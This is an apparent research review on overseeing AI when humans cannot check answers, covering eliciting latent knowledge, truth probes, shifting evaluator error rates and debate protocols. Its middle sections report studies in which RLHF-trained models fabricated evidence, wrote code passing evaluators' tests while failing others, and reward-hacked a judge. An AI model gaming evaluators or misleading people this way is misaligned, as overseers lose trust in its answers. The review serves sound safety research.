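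On an uncheckable case, the verdicts that are wrong can differ greatly from the verdicts a panel would correct. Suppose an argument has a flaw that nobody has the concepts to see. On a quick reading, 90% of evaluators accept it, and a panel would also accept it after a year of deliberation. The true error rate is 90%, but the panel would overturn only the 10% of verdicts that rejected the argument. A model that predicts corrections would therefore give an error rate of 10% and classify the only correct verdicts as errors.

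Longer deliberation and better assistance help the panel judge more cases correctly, but they don't show what the model has learned about cases the panel still can't judge. Machine-checked proofs provide a stronger test, because Lean can settle claims that would mislead any panel, and a model that predicts only human corrections would get those claims wrong. A model could still pass this test, though, by learning to predict what Lean would accept in mathematics and what people would accept everywhere else.

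### When the labels contain mistakes

The argument so far assumes that every training label is correct. Wrong labels make the problem worse, because a human simulator can reproduce people's systematic errors and fit the data better than an honest direct translator. If 50 of 10,000 labels reflect the same misconception, the simulator can match all 10,000, while the direct translator contradicts those 50.

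Such labels are also hard to recognise by looking for inconsistencies. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a 2025 paper, describes a task on which AI models far outperform people. Five annotators gave perfectly consistent labels, but only 60% of their labels on the test questions were right.

In an appendix on data errors, Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding this problem would in some sense require zero systematic error. They still consider it the lesser problem, partly because even perfect labels would not guarantee a direct translator. A training method that favoured the translator when labels were perfect should also tolerate a small number of mistakes, though nobody knows how many. As a rough guide, they suggest that if 10,000 labels are enough to learn the translator, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be harmless. If learning it takes a billion labels,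 the rate might have to be below 1 in a billion.

They suggest several ways to stay within the margin:

- Penalise an answer only if a person is confident that it is clearly worse than some alternative, so that arbitrary human choices don't count against an honest reporter.
- Train an AI critic to point out how the person might be wrong, and leave the case unlabelled if the person becomes unsure.
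- Develop training methods that need fewer labels, without making simulation easier to learn.
- Find the few labels that do most to push the reporter towards simulation, and recheck or discard them.

The first two rely on human confidence being trustworthy, at least after criticism. Christiano and colleagues think that people could reach the required accuracy on simple enough cases, such as whether a diamond is in plain view. But on harder questions, people in the experiments of Bowman and colleagues and of Recchia and colleagues grew confident in some wrong answers. Restricting the labels to very simple cases would reduce these errors but widen the gap between the training cases and the uncheckable ones.

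### A theorem about honest answers

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes part of this argument. In its main example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers see the same reports, but nobody measures sunshine, so the developers can reward an answer about sunshine only if it matches their own best guess. The system's answer is honest if it is the one to which the system assigns the highest probability.

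Suppose the developers call a day sunny if the report shows warmth and no rain, and this happens to be right for every report used in training. Later, the rain gauge jams at zero. On a warm, wet day, an honest system that has learned of the fault answers "not sunny", but developers who don't know about the fault would have rewarded "sunny". (Friedl and colleagues use a jammed wind gauge to illustrate changed conditions.)

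The theorem makes four main assumptions:

- The developers reward answers that match their best guess.
- Their best guess is always right in training, but wrong under some other conditions.
- The developers and the AI system describe the world with the same variables, so both mean the same thing by "sunshine".
- The training method is "indifferent" between AI systems that earn the highest possible reward in training, meaning that it might produce any of them.

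The proof compares two goals, giving the most probable answer and giving the answer that the evaluator would give.

1. The evaluator is always right in training, so the same answers are best for both goals.
2. Consider an AI system that pursues the second goal perfectly under all conditions. In training, it also does as well as possible on the first goal.
3. The training method might produce any system that earns the highest reward in training, so it might produce this one.
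4. Under some other conditions the evaluator is wrong, and there this system gives the evaluator's wrong answer.

The theorem shows only that training *may* produce a simulator, so no strategy is certain to produce an honest system. It gives no probability, and a strategy that produces an honest system 999 times out of 1,000 would be consistent with it.

Friedl and colleagues' result also applies only to training that depends on the system's behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that examine the system's internal activity. Even for methods that look only at behaviour, the result depends mostly on the assumption of indifference, which is that training might produce any system that fits the data. A simulator fits the data, so the conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption. Real training methods are not indifferent in this way, because they tend to find some solutions more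 easily than others that give identical answers. But Friedl and colleagues define indifference in terms of what the developers know, so developers who can't show that their method favours honest systems can't be certain of getting one.

A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the mistakes are "learnable", every AI system that earns the highest possible reward simulates the evaluator. A mistake is learnable if, given what the system can observe, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. For a yes-or-no question that the system can answer with certainty, this means the evaluator is wrong more than half the time on cases that look the same to the system.

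Even a very rare kind of learnable mistake is enough according to this theorem, because it assumes that the system earns all available reward. A real system might never learn a mistake that affects three labels in a million, and Christiano and colleagues hope to use this difference between real systems and the one the theorem assumes.

### Checks that need no correct answers

If a simulator's answers had some recognisable flaw, people could detect it without knowing the right answers. Christiano and colleagues describe one such check. In their example, some plans access the computer's memory in an unusual way, which people notice but consider unimportant. The predictor gives these plans a 49% chance of successful tampering and a 1% chance of protecting the diamond, so the video will look fine about half the time. People consider tampering and protection equally unlikely, so when the video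 looks fine, they give each explanation a 50% chance. The simulator therefore reports a 25% chance of tampering and a 25% chance of protection.

If tampering and protection were unrelated, both would happen together about 6% of the time, but the simulator's answers almost never include both. People could penalise this strange pattern. But a more elaborate simulator could adjust its answers to hide the pattern and might still be simpler or faster than a direct translator.

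The Alignment Research Center invited other ideas in early 2022. Its *ELK prize results* reports that the center received 197 proposals and gave prizes to 32, but had a counterexample to each of the main approaches. One approach looked for sudden changes in the reporter's answers. For example, a robber might hold up a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the diamond in its place. The screen takes one second to go up in the first attempt, half a second in the next, and so on, until in the tenth attempt it goes up between two video frames and nobody can see it happen. Between the ninth attempt and the tenth, a human simulator's answer switches abruptly from "gone" to "in the vault", while a direct translator's answers barely change.

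To use this check, developers need to know which situations are nearly the same. They could look for pairs that produce similar activity in the predictor, but very different situations might also produce similar activity, just as adding "not" to a sentence barely changes its wording but reverses its meaning.

### How often the worst case happens

A counterexample of this kind shows only that a method could fail. Christiano and colleagues study the worst case because they fear that a method that works on human-level AI could stop working soon afterwards, with little warning. They also find it quicker to analyse simple worst cases than to run experiments. But a developer choosing between imperfect methods also needs to know how they usually perform.

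Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this in an early experiment, reported in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained language models, small by current standards, to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in a question and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared. For example, when "Bob" appeared, a model would accept a sum if its first digit was one too high. The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognise correct answers. They trained the probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest.

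On Alice's questions, the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe could have learned to detect either. Probes on the model's middle layers mostly detected the correct answer, even when the model gave a wrong one, but probes on later layers sometimes detected the model's answer instead.

Mallen and colleagues measured the probability that a probe would give a random true statement a higher score than a random false one. Guessing would score 0.5. On the hard questions, Bob's answers scored 0.53 and Alice's scored 0.87. The best type of probe scored 0.79 on Bob's questions, about three quarters of the way from Bob's score to Alice's. The probes usually learned to detect the truth, even though the training data did not determine what they would learn.

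The experiment was easier than the diamond problem in several ways. The models already had the relevant knowledge, and light additional training had taught them a simple undesirable behavior. When the researchers retrained all of the model's weights instead, the share recovered by the best type of probe fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared. The hard questions also resembled the easy ones, except for details such as larger numbers or smaller cities. Most importantly, the probes had to distinguish the truth only from the model's own answers, not from the conclusions of a careful human.

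The 2026 paper *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* comes closer to that distinction. The researchers trained one probe to recognise true statements and another to recognise statements that people in a past era believed. The two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns in the model's activity. This suggests that a model can represent what people believe separately from what is true, which a direct translator would require. But the researchers warn that truth probes may detect how plausible a statement sounds. When people cannot check a case, the false statements they would accept are the ones that sound plausible.

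### Harder questions for probes

Later experiments have shown that a probe's success on harder questions depends on what makes them hard. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on single facts also worked on statements that joined two facts with "and", and somewhat less well on those that used "or". In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) increased the number of steps needed to check a statement. Probes trained on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" also worked on negations and pairs of facts, but did much worse on statements about how many cities in a longer list were in a given country.

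A probe trained on statements about two cities scored 0.57 on statements about five, little better than guessing, while a probe trained directly on the five-city statements scored 0.82. The model's activity therefore contained information about which five-city statements were true, but the probe trained on easier statements did not detect it. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did worse on sums with two, and worse still on sums with three.

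Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the harder statements they used were also longer, which may have contributed to the failure. Even so, the results are a warning for safety arguments, which usually require many steps. Canavan and colleagues also found that mentioning that someone agreed with one of the answers could mislead probes. People can form such opinions even on cases they can't check.

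A fair test of these methods should exclude from training the kind of deception that matters most. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, a 2023 paper, does this by including no trusted examples in which an AI system has tampered with every measurement. Labelling such an example would require another measurement, such as a person's inspection, which an AI system might also be able to fool.

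Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe no more accurate than people can still be useful if it makes different mistakes. A probe that has mostly learned what people believe would share most of their mistakes and so expose few of them. Its agreement with the evaluators could easily be mistaken for evidence that both were right.

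## How errors change when the evaluated system changes

By the time researchers have counted evaluators' errors on one AI system's answers, developers often have a newer system to evaluate. The error rate can change even if the evaluators and their habits stay the same, because it also depends on the answers they are evaluating. For example, an editor who catches every spelling mistake but never checks dates will miss almost nothing when the author can't spell, but will miss every mistake when the author spells perfectly and invents dates.

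In the earlier example of the Rogan–Gladen formula, evaluators accepted 80% of answers, including 95% of right ones and 30% of wrong ones, so about 77% of the answers were right. Suppose they also accept 80% of a new system's answers, but its mistakes are harder to spot and they accept 60% of them. The share of right answers is then only

(0.80 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60) ≈ 57%.

The acceptance rate has not changed, but evaluators now accept 257 wrong answers in a batch of 1,000, up from 69. If they accepted 85% of the new system's answers, it would look better than the old one, although only 71% of its answers would be right. Developers who still relied on the old false acceptance rate of 30% would estimate that 85% were right.

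Evaluators' error rate can change for two reasons. A new system may make different mistakes, some of which are harder to see. Or developers may have trained it on evaluators' approval, which favours the mistakes that evaluators miss.

### The same judges with different agents

The most detailed evidence about the first cause comes from AI judges. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) examines what happens when the judge stays the same and the AI agent it evaluates changes.

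One of Li's datasets contains 1,106 attempts by four agents to complete tasks on websites. Experts labelled each attempt a success or a failure, and 15 automated judges, 14 of them language models, also gave verdicts. The agents failed on different tasks, which could itself cause error rates to differ, so Li compared failures on the same tasks. All 15 judges wrongly judged the strongest agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, successful more often than the other agents, by an average of 5 percentage points. All 15 made this error less often for the weakest agent, Llama 3.3, than for the others, by an average of 6.7 points.

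Four agents are too few to establish a link with ability, so Li tested the pattern on 35 coding agents. Each had tried to fix the same 250 real software issues, and the projects' tests determined which fixes worked. The agents' success rates ranged from 20% to 78%. Three AI judges read each issue and the proposed fix but could not run the code.

| Judge | Median false acceptance rate | Lowest for any agent | Highest for any agent |
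|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% | 7.5% | 95% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66% | 9.5% | 90% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40% | 2% | 69% |

These ranges are partly due to chance and to which issues each agent failed to fix. But on the same issues, the judges accepted failed fixes from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 points more often than those from the weaker half. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and its adjusted false acceptance rate averaged 0.82. It was 0.94 in a follow-up on the same issues with eight versions of another coding agent, OpenHands. Judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' working fixes, but false acceptance rose faster, so the judges became worse at telling working fixes from failed ones.

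Li does not claim that greater ability causes this, because the agents differ in many other ways. One possible explanation is that agents persuade judges with confident closing messages. Li tested this by showing judges each fix alone, with the agent's own message, or with the same agent's message about another issue. On average, the messages had no detectable effect on false acceptance. Another possible explanation is that the tests wrongly failed some good fixes. A separate AI model's assessment contradicted the test result for 23% of the failures that most judges had accepted, but no more often for stronger agents.

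### Difficulty works in both directions

Li also examined how false acceptance depends on a task's difficulty, measured by how many of the other agents solved it. On the web tasks, the language-model judges accepted about 12% of failures when no other agent had solved the task, and 23% to 26% when at least one had. Failures on easier tasks may have been near misses that looked like successes. Li predicted the same pattern for code but found the opposite. False acceptance was 38 to 48 percentage points lower on issues that all of the other agents fixed than on issues that none of them fixed. After Li adjusted for differences between agents and software projects, the gap was still 20 to 24 points.

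An error model fitted to the web tasks would therefore have predicted the wrong direction for code. The web tasks also conflict, at least for false acceptance, with the assumption that errors never fall as difficulty rises. An agent's overall rate reflects both the agent and the tasks it fails, so two agents can have similar rates for different reasons.

Sometimes the evaluated system's habits matter more than its ability. In the simulated customer service conversations of Li's third dataset, agents were not supposed to use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. This rule was in the written policy, but the official scoring ignored it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke the rule in every conversation, while GPT-4o broke it in 43% of its successful retail conversations. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in nearly a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections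 of GPT-4o's. On the retail tasks, it put GPT-4o 18 points ahead of Claude, although GPT-4o was 9 points behind by the official scoring. Whether GPT-6 Sol was wrong depends on whether success includes following the policy, which developers have to decide before they count errors.

### Reusing an old measurement

It is tempting to measure an evaluator's error rates once and use them to correct the verdicts on every later system. Let *a* be the true acceptance rate and *f* the false acceptance rate measured on the old system, *a*′ and *f*′ the rates for the new one, and *s* the share of the new system's answers that are right. Then

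estimated share − true share = [(*a*′ − *a*)*s* + (*f*′ − *f*)(1 − *s*)] / (*a* − *f*).

In the opening example, this error is 0.30 × 0.43 / 0.65, or about 20 points, the difference between 77% and 57%. The error grows as *a* − *f* shrinks, so reuse is riskiest with evaluators who can barely tell right answers from wrong ones. If *a* − *f* is 0.2 and half of the answers are wrong, a 10-point rise in false acceptance makes the estimate 25 points too high.

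*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how this can reverse a comparison. Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions from two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. The judge was far worse at judging Gemma's answers, with *a* − *f* at 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

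Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the confident mistake, but the interval then put Gemma anywhere from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Prediction-powered inference, using labelled answers from each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at about 15 points. On mathematics questions, the judge's performance on the two models differed by no more than chance could explain, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind when the two were practically equal. Failing to find a difference in error rates is therefore weak evidence that a correction can be safely reused across models.

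Li found the same problem with successive versions of coding agents. Correcting each new version's results with its predecessor's error rates raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of 60 comparisons worse. The correction also magnifies sampling noise, so it would have increased the error somewhat even if the rates had been stable. In simulations with stable rates, the error grew by a factor of 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the real data.

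### Judges that know less than the system

An evaluator can also underrate a system that is more accurate than it is. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. The researchers then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Each model used as the key overrated less accurate models and underrated more accurate ones.

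Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 questions right and scores models by whether their answers match its own. A perfect model scores 80, because it disagrees with the judge on the other 20. A weaker model correctly answers 60 of the 80 questions the judge got right and none of the 20 the judge got wrong. If it gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 60% of those 20, it gains 12 undeserved marks and scores 72. The measured gap between the two models is then 8 points, while the real gap is 40.

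Human experts made the same kind of mistake in the physics test by Chandra and colleagues, where some of GPT-6 Astra's right answers were at first counted as wrong because they differed from the experts' own faulty solutions. Li's judges tended to accept wrong fixes from strong agents, probably because they had no solution of their own to compare and had to decide whether a fix looked right. As systems improve, evaluators who compare answers with their own may reject more right answers, while those who judge by how an answer looks may accept more wrong ones.

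### From AI judges to people

Human error rates may not vary as much. Li prepared a blind review in which two people would judge 489 fixes, but neither had submitted any verdicts when Li reported the results. Unlike Li's judges, human evaluators can run code and ask colleagues.

Two studies give reason to expect some of the same sensitivity. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that human evaluators of AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, so a system that writes longer answers with more citations could win more approval without being more accurate. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) showed people AI answers, half of them wrong, with different kinds of explanations. People who saw only arguments for an answer accepted many wrong ones. When people saw arguments for and against an answer, a smaller share of the answers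 they accepted was wrong. A developer who changes only how a system presents its answers may therefore need to measure human error again.

### How training on approval selects mistakes

The second cause of change can apply even to systems that start with the same ability and style. Suppose evaluators accept 10% of a system's visible mistakes and 70% of its hidden ones. Developers then train the system to produce answers that evaluators approve. The table shows two possible results for 1,000 answers, assuming that evaluators accept 95% of correct answers in both cases.

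| | Before training | Training removes visible mistakes | Training replaces visible mistakes with hidden ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible mistakes | 200 | 20 | 50 |
| Hidden mistakes | 100 | 100 | 250 |
| All wrong answers | 300 | 120 | 300 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 90 | 72 | 180 |
| False acceptance rate | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| All answers accepted | 755 | 908 | 845 |

The false acceptance rate doubles in both cases, although the evaluators are as good as before at spotting each kind of mistake. In the first case, the system has improved, and evaluators accept fewer wrong answers in total. In the second case, the system is no more accurate, but approval has risen by 9 points and evaluators accept twice as many wrong answers. A higher false acceptance rate therefore does not by itself indicate harm, but it does mean that the old rate no longer applies. An error model with a separate rate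 for each kind of mistake would still work here, but only if researchers knew the new mix of mistakes.

### An experiment with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on human approval, usually through a reward model. The researchers used two seven-billion-parameter models, which are very small by current standards. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs.

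For the story questions, the researchers tried one reward model trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and another trained on general chatbot preferences. They had too few human evaluations of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program.

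They then hired 35 people to judge the story answers, allowing three minutes per answer, and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge the programs, allowing ten minutes per program. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from before or after training. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both times, so differences in question difficulty cannot explain the change.

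| Task and training signal | False acceptance before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, evaluations of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Human approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while accuracy barely changed. This resembles the last column of the invented example. The trained story model made up evidence for wrong answers or quoted it selectively. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed others. A probe that had almost perfectly detected deliberately planted flaws in another model did no better than chance here.

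Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later found serious problems in the set-up, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). During training, the code cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions were impossible to answer from the remaining text. The reward models were not given the stories, so they could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. The critics repeated one of the three experiments, the one with general preferences, using full stories and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluations. The code also truncated about a third of the programming problems, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the programming result.

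Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. They also said they withheld the story from the reward model to represent people who lack time to check a long source.

The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training misleads people, but it does not undermine the finding that evaluators accepted far more wrong answers from the trained models. The faulty set-up also resembles uncheckable cases, because whoever gives the reward lacks the information to tell right answers from wrong ones. However, the model lacked this information too, whereas the AI systems of most concern would have it. Training with missing information also doesn't always reduce accuracy. When the critics gave the newer model the same shortened stories, it learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose.

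### Later evidence and possible remedies

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed a similar effect with an AI judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve mathematics problems, with approval from a weaker, fixed judge as the reward. Approval kept rising, but the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less informative about which answers were right. Developers without reference answers would see only the rising approval.

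The researchers then added a critic, which was rewarded for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. The judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer, and the solver's accuracy reached 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and did not fall back. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The critic helped only when its responses were limited to at most 150 words. Without a limit, it learned to persuade the judge almost every time by writing at length, which led the judge to reject correct solutions.

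Another remedy uses measured human errors directly. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) had five volunteers check each claim in a set of claims about images. They then trained models with correct answers, penalising a wrong answer more heavily if fewer volunteers had judged that claim correctly. Compared with ordinary training on correct answers, this raised accuracy by 6 to 10 points on the claims that people found hard to check. In a blind test, ten people caught 70% of the original model's false descriptions. They caught a larger share of the specially trained model's, in less time. But the penalty depends on both correct answers and human error rates, so it cannot be used directly on cases that humans cannot check.

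Training can also change which tactics mislead people. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how often people made poor decisions after talking to a shopping assistant. Before RLHF, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) were about equally harmful. After RLHF, paltering became more harmful, and vague, evasive wording became less so. A warning list based on the original assistant's mistakes would have had the wrong priorities for the assistant after RLHF.

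### Optimisation pressure and unfamiliar mistakes

Bowkis and colleagues argue that both causes will affect AI-written safety research. AI agents already make "alien mistakes" that reviewers don't expect. Training the agents on human approval then removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice, and further training could make the remaining ones harder to spot.

Reviewers may also have less time for each piece of research because agents produce it quickly. Agents may design the measures that later research tries to improve, and a hidden flaw in such a measure would affect everything that relies on it. In most sciences, later experiments would expose such errors, but in AI safety the first clear sign could be a dangerous system that developers have already released.

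People also write research to win approval. Bowkis and colleagues partly concede this by claiming only that AI research is under *more* pressure to win it. They also say that many current AI errors are fairly easy to catch. The experiments above suggest that how fast this changes depends on details of the training. The argument is strongest where a convincing wrong answer earns the same reward as a right one, which is likely to be common among cases that humans cannot check.

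### What to measure again

When the system changes, researchers should take a new random sample of its checkable answers and measure both the true and false acceptance rates on it. Having evaluators judge an old set of answers again can show that the evaluators have changed, but it cannot show whether the system now makes different mistakes.

A small sample is enough to detect a large shift. If researchers know the old false acceptance rate was 30%, they need about 20 wrong answers from the new system for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%, at the 5% significance level. In the opening example, 43% of the new system's answers are wrong, so researchers would have to check about 50 answers to find 20 wrong ones. Detecting a rise to 40% would take about 170 wrong answers.

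Researchers should also sort the new mistakes by kind, because they cannot tell from an overall rate whether a system has stopped making visible mistakes or has learned to hide them. If they use difficulty to predict errors, they should check that errors still change in the same direction as difficulty increases. If developers are training the system on evaluators' approval, researchers need to repeat these measurements during training, since the judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment became less reliable while the system was still learning.

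## Setting a limit on errors instead of predicting them

Researchers can measure evaluators' errors again whenever an AI system changes, but only on cases that somebody can check. For other cases, they could stop trying to predict the errors, assume only that errors are not too common, and design a procedure that reaches a safe conclusion no matter which cases the errors occur in. Researchers can do this while knowing less about the evaluators than an error model requires. For example, they don't need to know how fast errors increase with difficulty or have a model of evaluators' beliefs that satisfies belief model covering.

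### How debate works

The most detailed proposal of this kind builds on debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge and the winner earns a reward. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, hoping that a person could settle a narrow disagreement even when the whole problem was too complicated to judge.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large software change. One AI system writes the change, and another claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second disputes one step, which relies on a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the documentation is for a different version from the one in use. A person can check the version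 without understanding the rest of the code.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes debate as a shortcut to the answer people would reach by examining every possible argument and counterargument, a process too long to carry out. If people systematically misjudge some of the questions, that process can give a wrong answer and debate will reproduce it. Buhl and colleagues suggest comparing judges' verdicts with known answers in fields such as mathematics, but acknowledge that the results may not carry over to fields where nobody can check the answers. They expect getting good enough human judgements to be one of the hardest parts of making debate safe.

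### Letting the opponent overwrite human answers

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposed a way to make debate survive some of these errors. He was then at the UK's AI Security Institute. The procedure has five steps:

1. Researchers choose a distribution of questions, *μ*, and assume that people answer at most a share *ε* of the questions in it wrongly. Nobody needs to know which ones.
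2. One AI system, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and another, Bob, argues that it is false.
3. Bob chooses a set of questions that makes up at most a share *ε* of *μ*.
4. Whenever the debate reaches a question in this set, Bob may replace the human answer with any other answer.
5. The claim stands only if Alice wins anyway.

Suppose the claim is false, but people would accept it because they get certain questions wrong. Those questions make up at most *ε* of *μ*, so Bob can correct exactly those answers. If the claim is true, Bob can instead replace correct answers with wrong ones, so Alice needs an argument that survives any such set of changes.

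For example, suppose ten questions bear on a claim, each makes up 0.2% of *μ*, and people answer all ten in the claim's favour. If *ε* is 1%, Bob can overwrite five of the answers, so the claim survives only if the other five are enough to support it. When Alice loses, the claim may be false, or it may be true but supported by too few answers.

This reasoning assumes that Alice and Bob have unlimited computing power. Real systems could not find every weak point, and Bob could not write down a choice for every possible question. Irving therefore suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after Bob has seen the claim. Cliff chooses whether to overwrite the human answer to each question and is then reset to its original state. Researchers can sample questions from *μ* to check that Cliff doesn't overwrite too many answers. But Cliff would have to work out a good strategy in advance, which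 Irving says could be very hard.

### How anyone could know ε

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised two objections in the comments on Irving's proposal. The first was that experiments can't establish *ε*, because many of the questions people would have to answer have no known true answers to compare theirs with.

Irving replied that in some cases, researchers can compare ordinary answers with those of larger teams that have more expertise and time, which can be more accurate. This still relies on careful judgement, so it misses errors that both groups share. He also suggested raising *ε* until the procedure stops being useful for a task such as AI safety research, then lowering it a little, though he conceded that this option "isn't amazing". It gives the largest error rate the procedure can tolerate while remaining useful, but people's actual error rate could be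 higher.

Where true answers exist, researchers can check a random sample. If people are wrong on a share *ε* of questions, the chance of finding no errors in *n* checks is (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This falls to 5% when

*n* ≈ 3/*ε*.

About 300 error-free checks support a 1% limit on the error rate with 95% confidence, and about 3,000 support a 0.1% limit. If researchers find one error, they need about 475 checks in total to support the 1% limit.

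The sample has to come from *μ*. If 2% of the questions in *μ* are uncheckable, people could be wrong about all of them, so no number of checks on the others can show that *ε* is below 2%. Researchers could assume that people do equally well on checkable and uncheckable questions, but they were trying to avoid that assumption.

### Why the choice of questions is decisive

Dai's second objection used an analogy in which the debaters can consult, instead of a person, a perfect source of answers about whether any given computer program will eventually stop. The debate is about one program, and *μ* covers all programs equally. The answers that bear on this program are a tiny part of *μ*, so Bob can overwrite all of them. Alice then has little chance unless she can prove the result without the source. Irving's replies did not address this analogy.

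The objection is mainly about usefulness, because a procedure that rejects nearly everything will also reject false claims. Researchers could respond by choosing a narrower *μ*. If *ε* is 1%, Bob can overwrite every relevant answer when the relevant questions make up 0.5% of *μ*, but at most a tenth of them when they make up 10%. However, a 1% limit is harder to defend for a narrow set of difficult questions than for the questions people ordinarily answer.

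Irving himself warned that the questions debaters put to people could differ greatly from the ones people normally receive. Let *ν* be the distribution of questions in the debate, and suppose that no question is more than *k* times as common there as in *μ*. Adding up the questions that people get wrong gives

error rate in the debate = Σ *ν*(*x*) ≤ *k* · Σ *μ*(*x*) ≤ *kε*,

where both sums cover only those questions. The number *k* is the largest weight that researchers would need if they reweighted a sample from *μ* to match the debate.

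| Largest increase in how common a question is (*k*) | Highest possible error rate if *ε* = 1% | Error-free checks needed to limit the debate's error rate to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1% | 300 |
| 5 | 5% | 1,500 |
| 50 | 50% | 15,000 |
| 200 | 100% | 60,000 |

An error rate of 50% is easy to reach with *k* = 50. Suppose that 1% of the questions people normally answer are about one statistical method, and that people get all of these wrong. If half of the questions in a debate are about that method, people will get half of them wrong. Training could make such questions more common in debates, because a debater with a weak case benefits from raising questions that people misjudge.

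Bob's allowance must therefore use the same distribution of questions as the assumption about people. If both use the ordinary questions, Bob can overwrite every answer about the statistical method. False claims still fail, but so do true claims that depend on the method. If Bob may overwrite the answers to only 1% of the questions in the debate, he can correct only a fiftieth of the mistakes.

Researchers can observe *ν* by watching trained debaters, but they may not know *μ* well enough to calculate *k*. They could set *μ* equal to *ν*, which makes *k* equal to 1, but they would then have to justify *ε* for the debate's own questions, many of which humans may be unable to check.

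### Which arguments survive mistakes

Dai also asked what kinds of question have an argument that can survive errors. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) partly answers this with the example of a claim that is true if most published papers on a subject support it.

Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers support the claim. If the claim is false, at most half of them do, so Alice has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob can pick a random paper from the two thirds and has at least a

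(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

chance of exposing a false report. Eleven independent picks would expose one about 96% of the time. But if Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one false report is enough to change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. In Li and colleagues' version of debate, Bob can object that such an argument is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice loses.

The same arithmetic limits the chance that human mistakes overturn a conclusion. Suppose that each human answer about a paper has at most a 2% chance of being wrong. In the first argument, at least a quarter of the supporting answers must be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so the chance of this is at most 4 × 2% = 8%, even if the errors are strongly correlated. In the second, the limit is 50 × 2% = 100%, which is no limit. These factors multiply when arguments depend on other arguments, so if each answer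 in the first argument depends on another argument of the same kind, the limit rises to 4 × 4 × 2% = 32%.

This calculation assumes a limit on errors for every answer, which is stronger than Irving's limit on the average. A question that misleads nearly everyone would violate this assumption. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that formal analyses of this kind usually define correctness by human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as a problem for future work.

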